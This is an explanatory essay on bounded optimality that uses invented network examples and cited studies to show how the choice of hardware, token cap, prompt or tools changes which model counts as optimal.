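Even when these conditions hold, the rivals are only sequences of procedures from J on M, so a program can satisfy the theorem and still perform badly if J contains no good procedures. The guarantee also needs a further assumption to apply to a different machine. Suppose a program is within s of the optimum on M, a second machine runs the same set of programs, and no program's value differs by more than d between the two. By the same reasoning as in the proof, the program is within s + 2d of the optimum on the second machine. This bound is useful only if d is small. In the example with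 repeated tries, going from k = 1 to k = 4 with a perfect checker raises one network's value by 0.47, so d is at least 0.47 and the bound is at least 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network that was optimal for one try is 0.27 below the optimum for four.

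## How do the different machines rank the same networks?

The following example uses invented numbers to compare four networks on several machines. The task is to answer yes/no questions. Half require only looking up something stored in the weights, and the other half require a long serial calculation, like composing a list of permutations. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong or missing answer scores 0.

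| Network | Layers | Behaviour | Look-ups right | Serial questions right | Quality | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Answers at once | 100% | 50% | 0.75 | 1 |
| B | 8 | Always writes 16 steps | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 16 |
| C | 8 | Writes 16 steps for serial questions only | 100% | 96% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| D | 32 | Answers at once | 100% | 80% | 0.90 | 4 |

A, B and C have the same layout but different weights. Eight layers are too few for the serial calculations, so A guesses and is right half the time. B writes 16 tokens, the last of which is the answer. C must also distinguish the two kinds of question, which we suppose makes it slightly less reliable than B on the serial ones. D can finish 60% of the serial calculations within its 32 layers and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy on them is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

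The unit of time is one pass through eight layers. D takes 4 units, B takes 16, and C takes (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5 on average. These times follow the rule in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) that writing T tokens with N layers takes about T × N sequential layer calculations. The rule ignores layer width and the time needed to read the question.

### Which network is optimal on each machine?

If the machine is the 8-layer layout running a single pass, D is not a program for it. B writes only the first of its 16 steps and never reaches an answer, so it scores 0. C answers the look-ups but only begins the serial questions, so it scores 0.50. A is optimal, with a score of 0.75.

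If the same layout may run up to 16 passes and time carries no penalty, the values are the qualities in the table, and B is optimal with a value of 1.00.

If each unit of time on that machine lowers a network's value by 0.02, A is worth 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73, B is worth 1.00 − 0.32 = 0.68, and C is worth 0.98 − 0.17 = 0.81, so C is optimal.

The last machine is a chip that can run either layout for as many passes as needed. The first three networks keep their values, but D is now a candidate too, and its value of 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82 narrowly beats C's.

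| Machine | Time cost | A | B | C | D | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, one pass | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | – | A |
| 8 layers, one pass | 0.02 | 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.48 | – | A |
| 8 layers, up to 16 passes | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | – | B |
| 8 layers, up to 16 passes | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.81 | – | C |
| Chip | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | B |
| Chip | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | D |

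The three rows with a time cost of 0.02 show the effect of the machine most clearly. They use the same questions and scoring, but the optimum is A, C or D depending on the machine. B becomes optimal when the time cost is removed. This changes the goal but not the machine, because Russell and Subramanian count deadlines and time costs as part of the utility function.

### Changing the time cost

On the chip, each network's value is q − c·t, where q is its quality, t its mean time and c the cost per unit of time. Two networks tie when c equals the difference in quality divided by the difference in time:

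- A and D tie at (0.90 − 0.75)/(4 − 1) = 0.05.
- D and C tie at (0.98 − 0.90)/(8.5 − 4) ≈ 0.018.
- C and B tie at (1.00 − 0.98)/(16 − 8.5) ≈ 0.0027.

A is therefore best when the penalty per unit of time is above 0.05, D when it is between about 0.018 and 0.05, C when it is between about 0.0027 and 0.018, and B when it is lower. Without D, A and C would tie at 0.23/7.5, or about 0.031. Adding D to the program space makes it the best program in place of C between about 0.018 and 0.031, and in place of A between about 0.031 and 0.05.

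In practice, c depends on how much a mistake matters compared with a delay. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give each answer a reward of

−(cost of generating it + λ_L · latency + λ_E if it is wrong)

where λ_L is the price of a unit of waiting and λ_E is the price of an error, both in dollars. If generating the answer costs almost nothing, dividing by λ_E gives the same ranking as q − c·t with c = λ_L/λ_E. A time cost of 0.02 then means that an error is as bad as 50 units of waiting.

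They compared three reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, with three other models on difficult mathematics questions. When waiting cost no more than $5 a minute, the reasoning models were generally the better choice if an error cost more than $10. When waiting cost $10 a minute, an error had to cost more for them to be the better choice. The paper gives this higher threshold as $10 in its introduction and $100 in its results. The overall pattern agrees with the example, but the exact thresholds are less certain.

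An intermediate network can also perform best when the task itself rewards speed, without a separate penalty for waiting. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) tested language models in the fighting game Street Fighter and in simulated high-frequency trading. Making a model faster but less accurate improved its results up to a point, then made them worse.

The networks rank differently under a fixed deadline than under a steady time penalty. If late answers score 0, A is best for deadlines from 1 unit up to 4, D from 4 up to 16, and B from 16 onwards. C is never best. Its mean time is 8.5 units, but it needs 16 for every serial question, so with a deadline of 10 it would answer only the look-ups. Mean time therefore can't show whether a network will meet a deadline, though it is enough to calculate a steady time penalty.

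### Making the machine faster

Asymptotic bounded optimality, in its average-case form, lets a program run on a machine k times as fast while its rivals stay on the original. On the chip with a time cost of 0.02, the value to match is D's 0.82. A program of quality q and mean time t qualifies if some k satisfies

q − 0.02·t/k ≥ 0.82

D qualifies without a speed-up. C qualifies if 0.17/k ≤ 0.16, so it needs a chip about 1.06 times as fast. B qualifies if 0.32/k ≤ 0.18, so it needs one about 1.78 times as fast. A never qualifies, because it would stay at 0.75 even if it answered instantly.

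The constant factor therefore removes the differences between B, C and D, which are all accurate enough to reach 0.82 if they run fast enough, but A is too inaccurate to reach it at any speed. Less accurate networks can meet the standard when the time penalty is higher. At a penalty of 0.04, D is still optimal but is worth only 0.74, and A matches it on a chip four times as fast. At 0.001, B is worth 0.984 and none of the others can match it at any speed, since even C is right only 98% of the time.

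The optimum can change on a faster chip, because running everything k times as fast has the same effect as dividing the time cost by k. If the time cost starts at 0.02, C overtakes D on a chip more than 1.125 times as fast, and B overtakes C on one more than 7.5 times as fast. D still qualifies under the asymptotic standard, because that standard compares it with rivals on the original chip.

Extra speed does not help B or C on the machine that runs a single pass. If the limit were instead one unit of time on the chip, D could finish on a chip four times as fast, and B and C could finish every question on one 16 times as fast.

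### Do real models change places?

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran four models with token caps from 64 to 4,096. Their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and did not mention the cap, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
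|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 41.7 | 68.7 | 67.0 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 7.7 | 79.2 | 91.5 |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 62.4 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

The 70-billion-weight model ranks first under the lowest of these caps and third under the highest. Qwen-3 32B rises from last to second. Qwen-3 32B writes long reasoning before it answers, so a low cap affects it much as a single pass affects B.

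The smallest model came first on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when answers were capped at 512 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led the 70-billion-weight model by 51% to 50%, a difference that means little with 198 questions. On competition mathematics with the same cap, GPT-OSS 20B led overall, but Qwen-3 32B led on the problems that all four models finished. Their ranking therefore depends partly on how the scoring treats unfinished answers.

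A low cap can also hide progress between generations of models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of millions of tokens per attempt. At large budgets, newer models usually did better than older ones, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. The researchers also let models submit repeated answers, and in one condition told them whether each answer was right. In this report's terms, that condition adds a checker to the machine as well as more tokens.

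D's result is the least realistic part of the example. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning in models of different depths. Two of its benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions) and GSM8K, correspond roughly to the two kinds of question.

| Correct answers, % | Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers) | Qwen-2.5-32B (64 layers) |
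|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, direct answer | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, written steps | 90.5 | 95.2 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 23.1 | 39.9 |
| GSM8K, written steps | 91.1 | 93.8 |

Written steps raised the smaller model's score on GSM8K by 68 points. Using the larger model without them raised it by 17, a quarter as much. In the example, D closes 60% of the gap between A and B on serial questions. If it closed only a quarter, it would answer about 62% of them correctly and its quality would be 0.81. D would then never be optimal if it still took 4 units of time, because at the time penalty where A and C tie, both are worth about 0.72 and D needs a quality above 0.84 to beat them.

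This comparison is rough because the two models differ in width as well as depth, and the direct answers could be up to 32 tokens long, so they did not come from a single pass. The high scores on ARC-Challenge may partly reflect questions that the models saw in training. Serial questions in the real benchmark also vary in length. When the larger model answered directly, it was right on 54% of GSM8K problems with one calculation and 18% of those with four to six. When it wrote out its steps, it scored above 90% on both.

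C has a closer counterpart in practice. *DART* (2026) has a model write two short drafts without extended reasoning. If they agree, the model answers directly, and if they disagree, software sets a budget for reasoning. In most of the main comparisons, this was at least as accurate as always reasoning, with 32–73% fewer reasoning tokens. C takes 47% less time than B. But C's weights determine when it writes steps, whereas in DART software outside the network does. That software is part of the machine if only the weights count as the program, but part of the program if the chip is the machine.

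### What the example assumes

The optima in the table are the best only among the listed networks. The chip could also run A on the look-ups and D on the serial questions, if its memory holds both. This program would have a quality of 0.90 and a mean time of 2.5, so with a penalty of 0.02 per unit of time it would be worth 0.85, more than D. Even if identifying each serial question took an extra unit of time, the program would still be worth 0.84.

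There may also be better weights for the same layout. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), an agent that planned at length scored 0.92 when it had plenty of time but 0.05 under heavy time pressure, while an agent limited to quick reactions performed about the same in both cases. This looks like the choice between B and A. But *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) found that agents trained to reason under time pressure matched or beat a non-reasoning agent even under extreme pressure. Quick reactions may have seemed better because they were compared with weights trained for a machine without a clock.

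The example also subtracts the same amount of utility for every unit of time. Russell and Subramanian point out that, strictly speaking, no real task has a constant time penalty, because utility has a finite range and so an agent cannot keep losing it for ever. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, B would be worth −0.60, which makes little sense if the worst possible outcome is a wrong answer worth 0. The constant penalty is an approximation for short delays and small penalties per unit.

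Comparing the machines requires keeping the environments and the utility function the same. Suppose the share of serial questions is s instead of one half. On the chip at a cost of 0.02, C is worth 0.98 − 0.34s and D is worth 0.92 − 0.20s, so D is better only if s is above 3/7, or about 43%. With 40% serial questions, C would be optimal on the chip as well as on the 8-layer machine with 16 passes. An experimenter who tested the 8-layer machine on the even mixture and the chip on the 40% mixture would find C optimal on both, and could wrongly conclude that the choice of machine makes no difference. On the even mixture, switching from the 8-layer machine to the chip changes the optimum from C to D.

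## What makes one choice of machine better than another?

If switching machines can make D optimal instead of C, anyone can get the verdict they want by choosing the right machine, so critics can object that bounded optimality is trivial. If the machine includes a network's weights as well as its architecture, L_M has one member, which is optimal however badly it performs. If L_M includes any code that fits on the chip, probably no trained network is optimal, because some other program is likely to give the same answers a microsecond sooner.

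The trick also works between these extremes. The small network has 26 weights, 16 in its first layer and 10 in its output layer. If the first-layer weights count as part of the machine, 2^160 programs remain instead of 2^416, and a network with a terrible first layer is optimal as long as its output layer is the best possible for that first layer.

But many useful descriptions are relative in this way. Finishing first in a race with one entrant achieves nothing, but that doesn't make races meaningless. The charge does show that the choice of machine needs a reason that doesn't depend on the verdict. Freezing the 16 weights could be the right choice. Developers who adapt a public model to a new task often leave most of its weights unchanged and train only a small part, so for them the frozen weights are given.

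### Three places to draw the line

One can put into the program everything that the designer can change, and into the machine everything that the designer has to accept. One can instead call the machine whatever stays fixed while the search for a good program runs. Or one can call it whatever the agent itself cannot alter while it acts. For a typical language model, these criteria separate the parts as follows:

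| | Can the developer change it? | Does it change during training? | Can the model alter it while answering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Only by buying another | No | No |
| Architecture and number format | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Token cap | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text written so far | Only indirectly | Yes | Yes |

If the machine is whatever the developer cannot change, it is the chip. If it is whatever training holds fixed, it is the architecture with its token cap. If it is whatever the agent itself cannot change, it is everything except the text, including the weights. With a time cost of 0.02, network C is not optimal by the first standard, because D is worth slightly more on the chip. C is optimal by the second. By the third, every network is optimal, including C, because none has any rivals.

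The designer's control has the strongest precedent as a criterion, since it is the reason Russell and Subramanian gave for comparing programs. Its weakness is that designers control different things. A company that makes its own chips can change the chip as well as the network, while a firm that rents a model over the internet can change only the prompt and the software around the model. The same network is then part of the program for the first and part of the machine for the second. This is not a problem if the aim is to advise designers, because each learns which of its own options is best. But the claim that a network is bounded-optimal is incomplete unless it specifies the designer.

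Treating whatever stays fixed during the search as the machine makes the machine easier to look up, but the answer then depends on how the network was produced. Sun and colleagues searched over layouts, so the machine for a network from their search would be the chip, while the machine for an identical network from ordinary training would be its architecture. Even a single run may not identify one machine, since DeepSeek doubled the token cap in the middle of a training run. At its limit, this criterion allows only the weights that training can reach, which makes any network optimal after a single run.

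One test is to count whatever an agent cannot change as part of the machine. This is too strict for ordinary software, because a chess program that cannot rewrite itself would count as part of the machine. The test is still useful as a warning that something should not be treated as fixed if an agent can alter it while acting.

### Designing and explaining

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing two purposes. One is to decide what to build, and a designer doing this should count as part of the machine only what they cannot change. If an engineer is free to choose the layout but settles for C because it is the best network with eight layers, they miss D, a better network with a different number of layers.

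Explaining a finished network raises a different question, such as why A guesses on serial questions. One answer is that no weights for its eight layers do better in a single pass, and that training would probably have found better weights if they existed. The explanation needs both claims. The chip can't explain the guessing, because the same chip could run D. For this purpose, the machine should match the space that training searched, including how training ran the network to score it.

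### The dispute about limits in people

Cognitive scientists mostly use bounded optimality to explain behaviour. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis* that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any observed behaviour. Like Lewis and colleagues, they narrow the possibilities by assuming a limit on the mind, working out the best mechanism under that limit, and comparing its behaviour with people's.

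In *Humans*, Griffiths applies this to the exaggerated fear of rare disasters such as shark attacks. Suppose people judge an action by imagining a few outcomes and averaging how good or bad they are, and each imagined outcome takes time. In Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, a person who imagined each outcome only as often as it occurs would need to imagine 38 outcomes for a 99.9% chance of thinking of the bullet. With only a few imagined outcomes, the estimate varies least if each comes to mind in proportion to its probability multiplied by the size of its utility. If death counts as −1,000 and survival as +1, the person then imagines the bullet 99.5% of the time. On this account, a good program produces the exaggerated fear when it runs on a machine that has time to imagine only a few outcomes.

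An obvious worry is that the theorist chose the number of samples, and the bias would not be justified in a mind that could take a thousand. Commentators on Lieder and Griffiths complained that the approach does not restrict what may count as a limit, so the limits assumed in one area of psychology often have nothing in common with those assumed in another. For example, people tend to give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter states. They may be deciding perfectly from distorted internal probabilities, or deciding badly from less distorted ones. If the researcher can adjust the assumed distortion to fit the data, the data cannot distinguish these explanations. One proposed remedy is to set the limits for each person in advance and leave nothing to adjust, which very few studies do.

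Haas and Klein (2020) add that mental processes compete for shared resources within an episode, over a person's development and over evolution. A limit measured on one task may therefore reflect the resources other tasks were using. Language models have a similar problem, because they use the same weights for chess and translation. A model with the best weights for chess alone may play chess much better than one with the best weights for both tasks.

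The defence is to look for independent evidence of the limits. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, describes a cycle in which researchers derive an optimum, infer a limit from how people depart from it, build that limit into a new optimum and look for what is still unexplained. He compares it to research on gravity after Newton, which used gaps between calculated and observed orbits to work out what the calculation had left out. His *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* defends the method with a formal theory of learning. The cycle answers the critics only if each new limit predicts something besides the departure that suggested it. For example, a limit on samples inferred from a person's gambling should also predict, say, how that person's judgement suffers under time pressure.

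Engineers can look up a trained network's limits, such as its number of layers, number format and token cap, whereas psychologists would have to infer the equivalent limits in people. For trained networks, the dispute is therefore only about which known limits to hold fixed.

Someone who doesn't know which machine a network runs on can still use its score to rule out some candidates, because no program on M scores above V(l_opt, M, E). If a network that supposedly has A's eight layers and runs in a single pass scored 0.98 on the mixed questions, it would have to be taking extra steps somewhere. A score of 0.60 wouldn't show which machine the network runs on, because the weights might just be poor.

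### Limits that the agent can change

Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, doubt that the limits stay fixed at all. They write B for a person's cognitive limits and c for the mental operations that the person selects, and propose

B_(t+1) = L(c_t, B_t, E)

where L is a learning function. What people think about now affects what they can do later. With practice at two tasks, people can learn to represent them separately in the brain and do both at once with less interference. Grouping visual features into chunks lets working memory hold more of them, though less precisely.

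Some limits may be worth having. If several tasks share the same neurons, people learn them faster but find it harder to do them at the same time. Musslick and Masís suggest that we cannot follow two conversations at once because learning a language quickly is worth more to us.

Lieder and Griffiths treat the limits as fixed when they derive an optimum, and accept that large changes may require a new analysis. That works if the changes are slow or come from outside, but not if the agent can choose them. Suppose an agent has ten periods and earns 1 in each. It can spend a period practising instead, which earns nothing but adds 0.5 to its earnings in every later working period. With k periods of practice at the start, it earns

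(10 − k)·(1 + 0.5k)

in total. The maximum is 18, with four periods of practice. An agent that makes the best use of its current limits in every period never practises and earns 10. If it had only two periods, never practising would be right.

The 1995 definitions can handle this agent if the machine consists of the starting limits and the learning function L. The current limits then become part of the internal state, and the decision about when to practise is part of the program. The machine still fixes how practice changes the agent.

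Where to draw the line between machine and program again depends on who is asking. In the discussion after his talk, Griffiths recommended changing people's surroundings instead of their strategies. Robert Axelrod replied that one could also change their resources, for instance by teaching them calculus, and Griffiths agreed that this could change their strategies too. A teacher would count calculus as part of the program because it can be taught, but a psychologist explaining how a student solved yesterday's problem would count it as part of the machine because the student already knew it.

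### The prompt as the program

A trained language model can be the machine, with the prompt as its program. This is the natural choice for a firm that rents a model. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are 2^17,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The weights may take up billions of bits, but they are now part of the machine, so they are no longer among the programs being compared.

In principle, one setting of the weights is enough for every algorithm. Merrill and Sabharwal's token-by-token simulation of a Turing machine also works for a universal Turing machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine and simulates it. If the prompt contains that description followed by the data, the same transformer can answer any yes/no question that an algorithm can answer.

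This result holds only for the same idealised transformer as before, with weights built for the purpose and no token cap. It also doesn't show that prompting is efficient. A universal machine spends extra steps looking up its instructions, so an algorithm may run more slowly from a prompt than from weights dedicated to it, and that delay matters under bounded optimality.

Theorists have proved a related result for prompts made of arbitrary vectors instead of tokens. Given the right prompt, a single attention unit with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs, but the prompt may have to be extremely long.

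When the machine was the network architecture, the whole prompt was a percept. Moving the prompt into the program means splitting it, because the firm writes only the instructions. These become the program, l, while the customer's question is still a percept.

### Tools and learning after training

Many language models can call tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, by writing a request that the surrounding software carries out. Programs rank the same whether a calculator counts as part of the machine or the environment, provided that every rival can use it on the same terms. A program's value depends on what happens when it runs, and relabelling a fixed component doesn't change that. The classification does matter if the developer can redesign the tool, because the tool's code is then part of the program.

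Adding a tool can change which choice is best. Suppose the chip in the earlier example also offers a calculator that solves any serial question in 2 units of time. An 8-layer network could answer look-ups in one pass, and for serial questions use one pass to write a request and another to read the reply. Its mean time would be (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and its quality 1.00, so with 0.02 deducted per unit of time it would be worth 0.95, compared with 0.82 for D. Network A has the same layout but gains nothing from the calculator, because its weights don't produce calls to it.

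Models can also learn from their context. Given ten examples of a code, a model may decipher an eleventh message without any change to its weights. If the machine is the architecture and the program is the weights, the program hasn't changed. The examples are percepts, the text is internal state, and the same weights behave differently after different examples. If the program is the prompt, each example that arrives during the run adds to the program, so it doesn't stay fixed. The easiest fix is to count only the initial prompt as l.

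Choosing the machine is harder when a model keeps adjusting its weights while in use. Russell and Subramanian left agents that contain their own learner for future work. They expected that if such an agent's program was too small, the agent might have no stable optimal configuration and would have to keep rewriting itself as it became obsolete. We can still define l as the initial weights and the rule for updating them, and treat all later weights as internal state. But the criterion of "what stays fixed while the search runs" then doesn't help us choose M, because the search doesn't end.

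### When the environment runs the agent

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the fixed machine in stages. They begin with an agent that may rewrite itself: at each step its program returns an action and the program to use next, within a set number of steps and bits of memory. Next they let the environment interfere, so that the agent only proposes its next program and the environment determines the one it gets. Finally, the environment itself carries out the agent's computation. There is no separate computer any more, and no separate time limit. The best agent is

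π* = argmax of V(π₁) over all initial programs π₁ of at most l bits

where l is here a length. Only the initial program has a limit, and whatever the agent turns into later may be longer.

One of their examples is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a small block of cells, and utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial block is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. After the first few steps there may be no clear boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid, and the heart may drift away from the cells where it started.

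This is the most serious objection to separating machine from program, because the separation holds only at the start. Nothing is safe from alteration except the rules of the grid, so a list of what the agent cannot alter no longer picks out anything like a computer. Yet the definition still compares programs. Orseau and Ring describe the length limit as the number of bits that programmers are ready to write, and locate genuine choice only in the processes, such as programmers, that set the initial program. The designer's control therefore still draws a line in a world where the agent has no fixed hardware. (They add that the programmers are part of the environment too.)

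### Are neural networks programs at all?

Lee (2022), in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, denies that deep networks are fundamentally algorithmic. He reserves "computation" for step-by-step procedures on discrete data that begin with all their input and end with an answer. He concedes that networks run on computers but says no sequence of logical steps leads from a picture to the label "stop sign". He points out that the same program would make different decisions after slightly different training, so the data that training produced must explain its decisions.

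The best reply is that bounded optimality does not require programs to reason. Russell and Subramanian deliberately put no conditions on an agent's inner workings, and they allowed for agents that do the right thing without reasoning or planning. Their definition needs only a set of alternatives and a fixed way of turning each one into behaviour. Lee's own observation fits this definition well. His "program" is the code for the forward pass, M, and his "data" are the weights, l. Two training runs produce l and l′, and Agent(l, M) differs from Agent(l′, M).

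Lee also argues that computation in his sense leaves out interaction. A cruise control only has to keep reading the car's speed and adjusting the throttle. Without feedback, a computer would have to calculate 72,000 throttle settings before a two-hour trip, using a detailed model of the car and the road. This is a good argument against treating an agent as a calculation that runs once, but it doesn't apply to the machine of 1995, which takes in a new percept and returns an action at every step. A cruise control is a very short program on that machine, and its value depends on how the car responds.

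His point about hardware is harder to accommodate. He describes networks in which a fixed physical object, such as a random bundle of carbon nanotubes, does part of the computation. The bundle is naturally part of the machine, and the adjustable connections that read from it are the program. If those connections vary continuously, there may be no best program, as with real-valued weights. One can then ask only for a program whose value is within some small ε of the limit that the others approach.
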